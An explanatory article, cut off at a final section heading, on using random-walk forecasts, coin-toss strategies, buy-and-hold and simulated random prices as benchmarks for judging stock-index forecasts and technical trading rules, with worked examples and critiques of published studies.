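# Random-walk and random-strategy benchmarks for trading and forecasting stock indexes

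## What are index strategies and forecasts compared with?

Random-walk and random-strategy benchmarks are methods that require no insight, used to judge stock market forecasts and trading strategies. Examples are using yesterday's price as today's forecast, tossing a coin, and buying once and holding. A forecaster or trader who does no better than these methods has shown no skill, even if the record looks good by itself. Nearly anyone who holds a rising index makes a profit, and guessing the market's direction by coin toss is right on about half of all days.

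### Indexes, returns and positions

A stock index is a single number that tracks the prices of a group of shares, usually with more weight on the larger companies. The S&P 500, for instance, covers about 500 large American firms. Investors trade an index through funds and futures contracts that follow it. Its return over a day is the percentage change in its level. If Pₜ is the closing level on day t, then

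rₜ = (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) / Pₜ₋₁.

The return also includes dividends, but many published index series leave them out and so understate what a holder earned. The average return over time is called the drift of the index, and for most stock indexes it has been positive.

A trader who is long owns the index and gains when it rises. A trader who is short has sold the index without owning it, must buy it back later, and gains when it falls. A trader who is out of the market holds cash. Exposure is the position expressed as a number: 1 for fully invested, 0 for out, and −1 for short. Ignoring interest and costs, the trader's return for the day is exposure times the index return. A technical rule is a fixed procedure for turning past prices or volumes into buy and sell signals, such as "hold the index on the day after a rise, otherwise stay out."

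### Random walks, martingales and efficient markets

A random walk is a price process whose next change nobody can predict from past changes. In the plainest form, which Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* sets out for students,

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is a random step that averages zero. The best forecast of the next price is then the last one. A random walk with drift has a constant α as well:

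Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + α + eₜ.

A fixed step size in points makes little sense for an index that has grown fiftyfold, so researchers usually apply the second formula to the logarithm of the price. For small moves, the change in the logarithm is close to the percentage return.

Economists often define a random walk more strictly. In his review *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) requires successive returns to be independent of one another and to come from one unchanging distribution. Past returns are still useful under this definition because they are the best evidence of what that distribution looks like, but their order doesn't help predict future returns. The average of past returns is therefore a sensible forecast, and patterns in last month's chart don't improve it.

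A martingale is a weaker condition than a strict random walk. The expected next price, given today's information, must equal today's price, but the likely size of the move may vary from day to day. Fama reports that large daily changes in share prices tend to follow other large changes, in an apparently random direction. That pattern contradicts a strict random walk but is compatible with a martingale. Upward drift is incompatible with a martingale, because tomorrow's expected price is then slightly above today's. Mathematicians call a price whose expected next value is never below its present value a submartingale.

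The efficient-market hypothesis is that prices fully reflect available information. Competition is supposed to bring this about. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, traders who see a sign of high future values buy, bidding the price up until they can no longer profit from the sign. Fama distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only past prices, a semi-strong form, which covers all public information, and a strong form, which also covers private information. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, gives a more practical definition, under which investors in an efficient market cannot earn above-average returns without accepting above-average risks.

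Neither definition requires a random walk. Investors may demand a higher expected return in frightening times, which makes returns partly predictable even though nobody has overlooked a bargain. Malkiel acknowledges that later tests rejected the strict random walk for share prices, but those results therefore did not refute the efficient-market hypothesis. A random walk also does not establish every form of efficiency, because it rules out profiting from past prices but not from early news.

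Buy-and-hold owes much of its standing as a benchmark to a short argument in Fama's review. If the expected return on the index, given everything traders know at the time, is never negative, then no rule that sets exposure between −1 and 1 has a higher expected profit than buying and holding. Each day, the rule's expected return is its exposure times that non-negative number, which is at most what an exposure of 1 would earn, so the same limit applies to the total over all days. Fama concedes that market efficiency alone does not guarantee the premise, because an efficient market can contain securities with negative expected returns. The argument also assumes that cash earns nothing. If cash pays interest, the expected return on the index must be at least the interest rate for the conclusion to hold.

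### Where the idea came from

The random walk entered finance through a dispute among lawyers and economists over whether speculation deserved condemnation. During that dispute, in 1863, Jules Regnault, a French broker's assistant, published a book on chance and the stock exchange. According to Jovanovic (2001), in *Pourquoi l’hypothèse de marche aléatoire en théorie financière ?*, Regnault studied the price of the French state's 3 percent bond from 1825 to 1862. He assumed that a rise and a fall were equally likely at every moment, because if one had better odds, everybody would choose it. From this he derived the law that prices spread out in proportion to the square root of time, so the typical move over four months is twice that over one month. He concluded that the exchange was fair, but that short-term gamblers would end in ruin because they play for small moves and pay a brokerage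 fee on each.

Jovanovic (2018), in *New elements on Jules Regnault's Calcul des chances*, credits Regnault's book with the first statement of the random-walk hypothesis and its first validation on data. The validation was lenient. By Jovanovic's earlier account, Regnault took the even odds from prior reasoning. Regnault also kept a symmetrical bell curve even though he noticed that the causes of falls were fewer but stronger than the causes of rises, which does not fit such a curve.

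Louis Bachelier put the random-walk idea into mathematical form in a thesis he defended in Paris in 1900. Its principle was that "the expectation of the speculator is zero," which Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues (2000), in *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*, read as an implicit martingale. Bachelier also derived the distribution of prices by treating them as the limit of random walks with ever smaller steps. Courtault and colleagues show that mathematicians knew the thesis. A leading journal printed it, a 1908 book devoted a chapter to it, and Andrey Kolmogorov, a founder of modern probability theory, cited it. Fama wrote that the profession ignored the work for sixty years, which may be true of economists.

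In 1953, the statistician Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in nineteen indexes of British industrial shares and found that they looked as if a "Demon of Chance" had drawn them. Alfred Cowles had already compared professional forecasters with random choices in the 1930s. There was no rigorous theory for such findings until the economist Paul Samuelson and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot supplied one in 1965 and 1966. Fama's 1970 review brought theory and evidence together. Malkiel's book *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* popularized the conclusion in 1973 with a blindfolded chimpanzee who picks shares as well as the experts do by throwing darts at the stock pages. Malkiel later explained that the practical advice was to throw a towel over the pages instead, that is, to buy a cheap fund holding the whole market. Someone who trades only the index chooses when to be in the market, so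 the random benchmark makes that choice by tossing a coin.

### Scoring a forecast and scoring a strategy

A forecast is a number, such as 1,012 for tomorrow's close, and is judged by its error. A strategy determines what position to hold and is judged by its return after costs. Doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on the other. If a trader forecasts a gain of 0.1 percent and buys the index, and it then rises 3 percent, the forecast error is large but so is the profit. Another trader's forecasts may be off by very little each day but always have the wrong sign, so that trading on them steadily loses money.

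Two averages summarize forecast errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so a single day with a very large error weighs heavily in it. The best forecast depends on which measure is used. According to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, part of a standard forecasting textbook, forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimizes the absolute error, while forecasting their mean minimizes the squared error.

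The hit rate is the share of periods in which the predicted direction was right, so a tiny move counts as much as a crash. For strategies, the Sharpe ratio roughly adjusts for risk by dividing the average return above the interest on cash by the standard deviation of those returns. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if there were no skill.

### Five benchmarks

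| Benchmark | What it consists of | What a comparison with it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | The next price equals the last one | Whether a forecast has any information about the next change |
| Historical-mean forecast | The next return equals the average of all past returns | Whether a forecast adds anything to knowledge of the drift |
| Coin-toss strategy | Long or short each day with equal chance | Whether bets on direction do better than luck |
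| Buy-and-hold | Exposure of 1 throughout | Whether moving in and out earned more than staying in |
| The rule on simulated random prices | The same rule, applied to many artificial price series without patterns | Whether a rule's profit depends on patterns in the real prices |

The no-change forecast does well even outside finance. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple demand forecasts, cites a finding that half of the forecasts made across several businesses did not improve on it. It is even harder to beat for a stock index over one day, because drift grows in proportion to time while the random spread grows only with the square root of time, as Regnault's law states. Suppose an index has a drift of 0.03 percent a day and a typical daily move of 1 percent (invented but plausible figures). Over one day, the noise is more than thirty times the drift. Over 2,500 trading days, or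 about ten years, the drift adds up to 75 percent before compounding, while the typical random spread grows to only 50 percent. Ignoring the drift therefore makes little difference to a one-day forecast, but a trader who stays out of the market for ten years misses a large expected gain.

A coin-toss strategy is a weak benchmark in a rising market. Its long and short days cancel on average, so it gains nothing from the upward drift, and a strategy that is long most of the time will tend to beat it even without timing skill. Buy-and-hold captures all the drift, which makes it a harder benchmark to beat on profit. But it also bears the market's full risk, so a rule that earns slightly less while spending half its time in cash may have a higher Sharpe ratio.

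For the last benchmark in the table, a researcher simulates, say, 1,000 random walks with the drift and volatility of the real index, then runs the rule on each. If the rule earns at least as much on 300 of them as it did on the real prices, the p-value is about 0.3 and the real profit is unremarkable. Random series can look meaningful. Malkiel once had students chart the price of an imaginary stock by tossing a coin for each day's close, and a chart reader who saw it urged buying the stock immediately.

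Forecasts have a score of their own for such comparisons. Forecast skill is the reduction in error relative to a stated benchmark:

skill = 1 − (model's error / benchmark's error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, a survey of error measures, also uses a random-walk forecast as the benchmark for its relative measures.

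### One invented week

Suppose an index rose last Friday and closed at 1,000. A trader trades only at the close and follows the rule given earlier, holding one unit of the index on the day after a rise and none on the day after a fall.

| Day | Close | Change | Exposure | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,010 | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Tuesday | 1,020 | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Wednesday | 1,005 | −15 | 1 | −15 |
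| Thursday | 1,025 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 1,030 | +5 | 1 | +5 |
| Week | | +30 | | +10 |

The trader's rule made 10 points, more than the zero a coin-toss strategy makes on average but less than the 30 from buy-and-hold. Its lead over the coin toss could easily be chance, since 14 of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses would have earned 10 points or more, a p-value of 0.44. These results are also before trading costs. The trader sold on Wednesday evening and bought back on Thursday evening, so costs of 5 points a trade would wipe out the week's gain.

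A forecast's measured skill on the same prices also depends on the benchmark. The no-change forecast missed by 10, 10, 15, 20 and 5 points, a mean absolute error of 12. If the historical mean is a gain of 0.1 percent a day, or about 1 point, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers round, forecasting that gain each day gives a mean absolute error of about 11.4. A model with an error of 11.7 then has a skill of 1 − 11.7/12, or 2.5 percent, against the no-change forecast, and about −2.6 percent against the historical mean. Skill also depends on the error measure. The historical mean's skill against no change is 5 percent in absolute errors and about 6.5 percent in mean squared errors.

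If "in" counts as predicting a rise and "out" as predicting a fall, the trader was right on three of the five days, a hit rate of 60 percent. Guessing by coin flip would be right 50 percent of the time on average, and predicting a rise every day would have been right 80 percent of the time.

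## What would a trader with no skill earn?

Someone with no skill still collects part of the gain in a rising market. In the invented week, the index gained 30 points and the trader held it on four of the five days. Picking four days at random would have made 24 points on average, so the trader's 10 points were a poor result, even though they beat the coin toss.

### Exposure and timing

The same reasoning splits any strategy's return into a part that comes from exposure and a part that comes from timing. Let eₜ be the exposure on day t, which the trader chooses before the day begins, and let xₜ be the index premium, meaning the index return above the interest on cash. The strategy earns a premium of eₜxₜ that day. Write ē and x̄ for the averages of exposure and premium over the whole record. The covariance of the two is the average product of their deviations from those averages:

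cov(e, x) = average of (eₜ − ē)(xₜ − x̄).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves the average of eₜxₜ minus ēx̄, so

average of eₜxₜ = ēx̄ + cov(e, x).

The term ēx̄ is what a constant position of the same average size would have earned. The covariance is positive if the trader held more of the index on its better days. A random strategy sets exposure without regard to what comes next, so its covariance averages zero over many tries. Timing skill can therefore affect only the covariance, although luck also affects it in any finite record.

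Suppose the index premium is 6 percent a year. A random strategy that is in the market 60 percent of the time earns 3.6 percent on average. If a rule with the same exposure earns 4.5 percent, the extra 0.9 points come from timing. This timing gain is the covariance between exposure and the premium. For a rule that is always fully in or fully out, it equals q(1 − q) times the gap between the average premium on days in and days out, where q is the share of days in. Here q(1 − q) is 0.24, so the gap is 3.75 points. The premium averaged 7.5 percent a year while the trader held the index and 3.75 percent while the trader did not. Buy-and-hold still earned more than the rule because the premium was positive on the days out.

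In the invented week, average exposure was 0.8 and the index rose by an average of 6 points a day, so exposure alone would have earned 4.8 points a day. The trader made 2 points a day, so timing lost 2.8.

A random strategy that is in the market 60 percent of the time has the same average return as a constant 60 percent holding but is riskier. If the standard deviation of the index return is σ, the constant holding has a standard deviation of 0.6σ. The random strategy has one of about √0.6 × σ, or 0.77σ, because switching in and out of the market adds variation without adding return. A trading rule can therefore have a better Sharpe ratio than the random strategy but a worse one than an investor who never trades.

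### Hit rates in a rising market

Hit rates follow the same logic. Let p be the share of days on which the index rises and q the share of days on which a forecaster predicts a rise. If the forecaster has no skill, predictions and outcomes are unrelated, and Alpha Architect's *Pitfalls When Assessing Market Timing Strategies* (2019) gives the expected hit rate as

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If an index rises on 53 percent of days, someone who always predicts a rise is right 53 percent of the time, which is the best an unskilled forecaster can expect. A fair coin is right 50 percent of the time, however often the index rises. A weighted coin that predicts a rise 53 percent of the time has an expected hit rate of 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2 percent, so matching the frequency of rises gains almost nothing. Any unskilled forecaster who predicts a rise more than half the time will beat a fair coin on average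 in such a market, so the fair coin is as weak a benchmark for hit rates as it is for profits. The effect is larger for monthly forecasts, since the S&P 500 rises in about 60 percent of months. An unskilled forecaster who predicts a rise 90 percent of the time would then be right 58 percent of the time.

Alpha Architect shows how this can mislead, using a rule that buys American stocks when the consumer price index rises over the month and sells when it falls. From 1960 to 2018 the rule called the market's direction correctly in 57 percent of months, while the best of 1,000 simulated fair coins scored 56 percent. The rule beat the fair coins because it nearly always predicted a rise, as consumer prices rose in 88 percent of months, and the market rose in 62 percent. By the formula above, a coin with the same bias would have scored 59 percent, slightly better than the rule. The rule's Sharpe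 ratio was 0.31, against 0.42 for buy-and-hold.

The hit rate again equals the formula's value plus a covariance term, here twice the covariance between predicted and actual rises. In the invented week, the trader predicted a rise on four days of five, and the index rose on four of the five. An unskilled forecaster who predicts rises that often would score 68 percent on average, so the trader's 60 percent was below the unskilled average.

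### The spread of luck

An unskilled forecaster rarely scores exactly the expected hit rate. Each forecast counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and if the chance of being right is h, the variance is h(1 − h). That is very close to 0.25 for any h near one half. The average of n independent forecasts therefore has a standard error of about

√(0.25 / n).

Over 250 trading days, or about a year, the standard error of a fair coin's hit rate is 3.2 percentage points. About 95 percent of fair coins score within two standard errors of 50 percent, or between 44 and 56 percent, so a hit rate of 53 percent over one year is unremarkable. Over ten years the standard error shrinks to 1 point, and 53 percent is three standard errors above a fair coin, but someone who predicted a rise every day would have scored just as well. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a poor choice of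 benchmark. The consumer-price rule had 708 months of data, which put its 57 percent hit rate nearly four standard errors above the fair coin's 50 percent, the wrong benchmark.

Luck also makes profits vary, often so widely that comparing a strategy with one random trader is worthless. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) traded one small Nasdaq-100 futures contract on a pretrained model's daily forecasts and made $4,682 over 349 sessions. Trading on coin tosses makes zero on average before costs, but the luckiest 5 percent of 200 sets of random directions made about $16,000 or more. Holding the contract throughout made $13,587.

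The center of such a distribution is easier to predict than its width. Metcalfe (2018), in *The mathematics of market timing*, simulated 100,000 investors who each quarter from 1993 to 2017 moved all their money into either an American stock fund or a bond fund. They chose stocks at random with a probability of 64 percent, the share of quarters in which stocks did better. The median investor ended up very close to a fund that held 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds, much as the exposure identity suggests.

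Compounding gives the distribution of results a long upper tail, so fewer than half of all paths beat the average, which a few very lucky paths pull up. Metcalfe also concludes that market timing is more likely to lose than to win, because this skew puts the most common result below the median. That goes too far, since half of all paths beat the median by definition.

### Three ways to simulate luck

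If k out of N simulated results without skill are at least as good as a strategy's actual result, its p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

The added 1s count the actual result as one of the possible outcomes. They also prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of simulations could justify. Someone who reports only the best of many rules needs a stricter test, because the luckiest rule tends to have a small p-value even if none of the rules has skill.

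A researcher can keep the real prices and move the positions. The following recipe comes from *Failure of Genetic-Programming Induced Trading Strategies*, by Chen and Navet, who call the result lottery trading:

1. Count the strategy's days in the market and its trades. Suppose it was in for 600 days out of 1,000 and made 20 trades, ten purchases and ten sales.
2. Cut the 600 days at random into ten stretches.
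3. Insert the stretches at random places among the 400 days out, so that they cannot overlap.
4. Calculate what these positions would have earned on the real prices, after costs, and repeat many times.

Each repetition is a matched random strategy. It faces the same rallies and crashes as the original, with the same exposure and number of trades, but any link between its positions and the returns that follow is accidental. The researcher moves whole stretches because shuffling the 1,000 days one by one would produce about 480 trades instead of 20, and trading costs alone could then make the original look skilled. The random cuts change how long each holding lasts, which a researcher can avoid by rearranging the strategy's own holding periods. Comparing average returns can also overlook a rule that earns an ordinary return at low risk by staying out of the market in turbulent months. Comparing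 Sharpe ratios would detect such a rule.

If costs and the number of trades don't matter, the full distribution for the invented week has only five members. Staying out on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday would have gained 20, 20, 45, 10 or 25 points respectively. The average is 24, which matches the identity. The trader stayed out on Thursday, the worst choice of the five, so every arrangement did at least as well and the p-value is 1, compared with 0.44 against the fair coin.

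A researcher can also shuffle the returns instead of moving the positions, then run the rule again. Levich and Thomas (1991), in *The Significance of Technical Trading-Rule Profits in the Foreign Exchange Market*, did this for futures on five currencies from 1976 to 1990. They tested nine rules. Six were filter rules, which buy once the price has risen a set percentage from its latest low and sell short once it has fallen by the same percentage from its latest high. The other three compared a short-term average of past prices with a longer one. For each currency, they shuffled the roughly 3,800 daily changes in the logarithm of the price 10,000 times, building a new price series each time. They then ran every rule on every series and ranked its profit on the real prices against its profits on the shuffled ones.

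Reshuffling alters only the order of the daily price changes, so the first and last price, and therefore the drift, stay the same. If the order held no useful information, a rule's profit on the real prices would be equally likely to take any rank among its profits on the reshuffled ones. In 31 of the 45 combinations of rule and currency, the real profit ranked in the top 1 percent, and in another eight it ranked in the top 5 percent. The remaining six were profitable but not significantly so. The 45 results are not independent, since several of the rules resemble one another and all five currencies trade against the dollar. The filter rules' average profit fell from about 7 percent a year in the first ten years to 4 percent in the last five.

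The average profit on the shuffled series was close to zero, as expected for currencies with almost no drift. Stock indexes tend to rise, so a rule that is usually long would make money even on shuffled index returns, and the test would rightly require a higher profit as evidence of skill. However, shuffling breaks up the calm and turbulent periods that Fama described. Those periods affect how widely lucky profits vary, so the p-value can be wrong even when nobody can predict the direction of prices.

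Giving the real returns random signs avoids this problem. The researcher keeps the size and date of every move, tosses a coin for its direction, and rebuilds the price series. Turbulent days stay where they were, but any pattern in direction disappears. The index's upward drift disappears too, so a rule that is mostly long would look skilled by comparison. To preserve the drift, the researcher can subtract the average return, randomize the signs of what remains, and add the average back. Random signs also make large rises as likely as large falls, which matters if crashes tend to be sharper than rallies.

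Upadhyay used random signs to check a measure of forecasting skill. The measure was applied to a trivial rule, which forecasts that the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes. Upadhyay made twelve forecasts a day for Nasdaq-100 futures and calculated the rank correlation between each day's forecasts and the price moves over the half hour after each one. The correlation averaged 0.35, which would be remarkable if it reflected skill, but it still averaged 0.33 over 200 simulations with random signs (p = 0.09). This happens because the measure compares each price with others from the same day, including later ones. A price that is high for the day tends to be followed by lower ones, so forecasting a fall from it scores well in hindsight, even on a random walk.

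| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, in blocks | All real prices, the exposure and the number of trades | The link between positions and later returns |
| Order of returns | First and last price and every daily return | Trends, reversals, and calm or turbulent spells |
| Signs of returns | The size and date of every move | Patterns in direction, drift, and differences between rises and falls |

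### How accurate must a market timer be?

A trader can have real timing skill and still earn less than buy-and-hold. Sharpe (1975), in *Likely gains from market timing*, estimated how much skill is needed to match it. An investor who switches between American stocks and cash must forecast the coming year correctly at least seven times in ten, according to the summary in *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* (Buzzacchi and Ghezzi, 2021). Buzzacchi and Ghezzi repeated the analysis with newer data and a better estimate of commissions, and simulated many managers of equal accuracy. The odds improved somewhat, but the conclusion held. Damodaran, in *Dreaming the impossible dream?*, reports a break-even accuracy of 70 to 80 percent in simulations of the Canadian market.

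Simple arithmetic explains why the figure is so high. Suppose stocks beat cash by 15 percent on average in two years out of three and trail it by 12 percent in the third (invented but plausible figures). Good years then contribute U = 10 percent a year to the long-run average and bad years take away D = 4 percent, so buy-and-hold earns a premium of 6 percent. A timer who is right with probability a in both kinds of year earns aU − (1 − a)D. This equals the buy-and-hold premium when

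a = U / (U + D),

which here is 10/14, or 71 percent.

In this example, a timer who is right 60 percent of the time earns a premium of 4.4 percent. The timer is in the market 53 percent of the time, and a random strategy with the same exposure would earn 3.2 percent. Timing therefore adds 1.2 points but still leaves the timer 1.6 points behind buy-and-hold, because the timer acts on every forecast. When this timer predicts a bad year, the chance of a good one is still 57 percent and the expected premium is still above 3 percent, so it is sensible to stay invested. The expected premium after a forecast of a bad year falls to zero when accuracy reaches 71 percent.

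Clarke, FitzGerald and colleagues (1989), in *Market Timing with Imperfect Information*, disputed the belief, which they traced to Sharpe, that only superior forecasters can beat buy-and-hold. They argued that a timer who follows optimal rules can expect both higher returns and lower risk. In their example, an optimal timer would sell only on strong warnings.

The two kinds of mistake also have different costs. An article from CAIA, an association of investment professionals, describes a study of the years 1926 to 1983 by Jess Chua and Richard Woodward. It found that investors who caught only half of the bull markets (long rises) trailed buy-and-hold even if they avoided every bear market (long fall). In the example above, a timer who is right about half of the good years and all of the bad ones earns 5 percent, also less than the 6 percent from buy-and-hold.

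Sharpe's seven in ten applies to yearly decisions. The break-even formula can be rewritten as

a = ½ (1 + x̄ / m),

where x̄ is the average premium and m = U + D is its average size regardless of sign. Over a year these were 6 and 14 percent. Over a day, with a premium of 0.03 percent and an average move of 1 percent, the required accuracy is only 51.5 percent, because a day out of the market costs so little drift. The calculation leaves out trading costs, which a daily trader pays far more often, and assumes that forecasts are as accurate for large moves as for small ones.

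A trader with no skill also has a better chance of beating buy-and-hold in some periods than in others. *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels* (Bauer and Dahlquist, 2001) compares buy-and-hold with the possible ways of switching between large American stocks and Treasury bills. For the twenty quarters from 1995 to 1999 there are 2²⁰ such sequences, just over a million, and buy-and-hold beat about 99.8 percent of them. In 1994, about 591 out of 1,000 managers who chose at random each month would have beaten buy-and-hold. If 650 had beaten it, Bauer and Dahlquist ask, should all 650 have earned a bonus? The extra 59 would be nearly four standard errors if the managers chose independently, so the group would show some skill. But most of the 650 would have beaten buy-and-hold by chance anyway, and nobody could identify the skilled ones from that year's results alone.

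A random trader misses good and bad days in the same proportion. *(So) What If You Miss the Market’s N Best Days?* (2025), from the investment firm AQR, rejects as meritless the popular argument that investors shouldn't time the market because missing a handful of the best days ruins their return. One can equally well pick out the worst periods, though either choice requires perfect hindsight. Damodaran cites a calculation that missing the 50 weakest months between 1946 and 1991 would have raised an investor's annual return from 11.2 to 19 percent.

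### An unpredictable market or a poor search?

When a computer program fails to find a profitable rule, either the market has no usable pattern or the program is bad at finding one. Chen and Navet devised pretests to determine which is the case for genetic programming, in which a computer starts with random trading rules, keeps the ones that were most profitable on past data, and combines and alters them over many generations. They complain that researchers in this field typically get unconvincing results and propose improvements without settling which explanation is correct.

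Comparing a trader's returns with buy-and-hold doesn't show whether the trader has skill, because almost any strategy beats buy-and-hold in a steadily falling market and almost none does in a steadily rising one. We therefore learn little about genetic programming from studies that find it does better than buy-and-hold in bear markets and worse in bull markets.

Chen and Navet use two random benchmarks instead. One is lottery trading, with exposure and number of trades close to those of the evolved rules. The other is a random search. It creates as many different rules as genetic programming tries (up to 50,000 in their setup), but at random, without evolution, and then selects those that did best on past data. Lottery trading uses no information from past prices, whereas a randomly created rule may hit on a real pattern. Comparing both kinds of rule with lottery trading on later data gives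 four possible outcomes:

| Evolved rules beat lottery trading | Random search beats lottery trading | Chen and Navet's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Evidence that there is nothing to learn |
| Yes | Yes | Evidence that there is something to learn |
| Yes | No | There may be something to learn |
| No | Yes | There may be something to learn, but evolution makes the rules worse |

If there seems to be something to learn, comparing evolved rules directly with random search tests whether the evolution is worthwhile.

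Chen and Navet tried this on the main indexes of Canada, Japan and Taiwan in three two-year periods between 1999 and 2004, making nine cases. Genetic programming and random search both beat lottery trading in four cases, neither did in three, and only genetic programming did in two. Genetic programming beat random search in three of the nine. Chen and Navet infer that their program may find only simple regularities, which a random search usually finds too.

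They checked this against the results of an older program by other programmers. In two of the three cases where the pretest suggested there was nothing to learn, the older program lost 18 and 5 percent. In the third, Canada in 1999 and 2000, it did well, so a negative pretest doesn't rule out success by a different program. A positive pretest doesn't guarantee a good investment either. In Canada and Taiwan in 2003 and 2004, the new program beat lottery trading but returned 5 and −4 percent, while buy-and-hold returned more than 30 percent. By the exposure identity, the new program's timing gains were too small to make up for the market rise it missed.

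The statistical test behind these results is also limited because, in each case, Chen and Navet's 50 runs of genetic programming all traded on the same two years of prices. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the program performs in those years, but they add no evidence about how it would perform in other periods.

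## Do coin-toss traders do as well as technical rules?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Are random trading strategies more successful than technical ones?*, in which Biondo, Pluchino and colleagues (2013) tested a coin toss against four fixed rules on four stock indexes. They conclude that over long periods the rules predicted the market no better than the coin, and that the coin was also "much less risky." The first conclusion holds for the direction of daily moves, which is all they scored. The second seems to come from comparing the average of ten coins with a single rule.

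### Five strategies on four indexes

Every evening, each strategy predicts whether the index will close higher or lower the next day, using only past closes. The five strategies are:

1. Coin toss. Predict a rise or a fall with equal chance.
2. Momentum. Subtract the close of seven days ago from today's close. Predict a rise if the difference is positive and a fall if it is negative.
3. Relative strength index (RSI). Add up the rises of the last 14 days (U) and the falls (D), and calculate RSI = 100 − 100/(1 + U/D). This equals 100 × U/(U + D), so rises of 6 percent and falls of 4 percent give an RSI of 60. Then look for a divergence, meaning two peaks or two troughs between which the price slopes one way and the RSI the other. Treat a divergence as a sign that the trend of the last 14 days is about to reverse.
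4. Bet against yesterday. Predict a fall after a rise and a rise after a fall.
5. Moving average convergence divergence (MACD). Keep two running averages of the index, one over 12 days and one over 26. Each day, move each average toward the latest close by a fraction 2/(x + 1) of the gap, where x is 12 or 26. The MACD is the 12-day average minus the 26-day average. Predict a rise if the MACD is above its own 9-day running average, and a fall if it is below.

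Momentum and MACD follow trends, while the bet against yesterday and the RSI rule predict reversals. Biondo and colleagues do not explain how their program finds the peaks and troughs, so nobody could reproduce the RSI rule exactly from their description. They also mislabel a predicted fall as "bullish" when they define the bet against yesterday, although the formula is clear.

| Index | Period | Trading days | Highest average hit rate |
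|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE UK All-Share | January 1998 to August 2012 | 3,714 | Momentum |
| FTSE MIB (Italy) | December 1997 to June 2012 | 3,684 | Bet against yesterday |
| DAX (Germany) | November 1990 to August 2012 | 5,493 | RSI |
| S&P 500 | September 1989 to June 2012 | 5,750 | Bet against yesterday |

Biondo and colleagues cut each record into 3, 9, 18 and 30 windows of equal length. On the S&P 500, the windows ranged from about 1,917 days down to 192. They ran every strategy ten times in each window and averaged the hit rates. A strategy could do much better or worse than 50 percent in a single window, but over all windows the five strategies' averages stayed close to 50 percent on every index. The small leads in the table's last column looked "purely coincidental" to them.

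That reading is reasonable, because four unskilled rules competing on four unrelated indexes would produce at least one repeat winner about nine times in ten (1 − 4!/4⁴). The two wins for the bet against yesterday are therefore little evidence of skill. The different window lengths add no evidence about the averages, because the average hit rate over equal windows is the hit rate over the whole record, whether there are 3 windows or 30.

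### What a hit rate near 50 percent leaves out

A hit rate near 50 percent is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems, because an edge large enough to matter could go unnoticed in these data. Over a whole record, the standard error of one rule's hit rate is 0.7 percentage points on the S&P 500 and 0.8 on the Italian index, so a rule that was truly right 51.5 percent of the time could easily score 50.5 percent. In the earlier example of a daily market timer, 51.5 percent was enough to match buy-and-hold before costs.

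Biondo and colleagues leave out the investor who predicts a rise every day. On an index that rises on most days, that investor would be right more often than any strategy with a hit rate near 50 percent. They also ignore the size of the moves. In an invented example, a rule is right on 45 percent of days, earning 1.3 percent on each, and loses 0.9 percent on each of the others. It makes about 0.09 percent a day before costs, although a coin would be right more often. Trend followers often hope for this pattern of rare large gains and frequent small losses, which a comparison of hit rates cannot detect.

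Alex Castaldo made much the same complaint when the study was new, after Jia (2013), in *Computer Simulations Reveal Benefits of Random Investment Strategies Over Traditional Ones*, shared a news article about it on the website Daily Speculations. Castaldo replied that real-world success means making money relative to the risk taken, and that the study did not even show whether the technical rules would have worked with real money. Castaldo also noted that the news article had changed "technical" strategies to "traditional" ones. Few pension funds manage their portfolios with technical rules such as MACD, so the experiment fell far short of supporting the headline.

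### The Hurst exponent

Biondo and colleagues explain their results by how strongly the market trends. They measure this with the Hurst exponent H, which describes how fast price swings grow with time. For each day t, take the gap between the index P and its average over the last n days, Aₙ. The typical size of that gap is

σ(n) = √(average of (Pₜ − Aₙ(t))²).

Repeating this for many values of n gives the exponent H for which σ(n) grows in proportion to nᴴ. For a random walk without drift, H is 0.5, as in Regnault's square-root law. A higher H suggests that moves tend to continue, and a lower H suggests that they tend to reverse.

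Over each full record, H was very close to 0.5. Biondo and colleagues then recalculated it in a 1,000-day window, which they moved forward 20 days at a time. The local values differed considerably from 0.5, and they took this as evidence of "significant local correlations." In their view, such correlations let a rule do well for a while but cancel out over the long run.

They report no test of whether the local variation is larger than chance would produce. Estimates from 1,000 days of a pure random walk would also scatter around 0.5, especially since the calculation uses values of n up to 500, and a 1,000-day window contains only two non-overlapping stretches of that length. Neighboring windows share 980 of their 1,000 days, so a chance deviation persists from one estimate to the next and looks like a lasting phase of the market. The British record contains only three non-overlapping windows,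 and the American record five.

Drift can also raise H when there is no correlation at all. If an index follows a random walk with drift μ and a daily standard deviation s, then approximately

σ(n)² = s²n/3 + μ²n²/4.

The first term comes from the random steps. The second arises because an n-day average lags about n/2 days behind the price, so a rising price sits about μn/2 above it. For example, if a strong bull market has a drift of 0.08 percent a day and daily moves of 1 percent (invented figures), σ(n) grows about 12.7-fold between n = 10 and n = 500, whereas the square-root law alone would give a factor of 7.1. This growth matches an exponent of about 0.65, even though every daily step is independent of the last.

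A researcher could settle this with the drift-preserving version of the random-sign simulation described earlier. If H varied no more in the real series than in the simulated series, the local correlations would have no support.

### Ten coins are calmer than one

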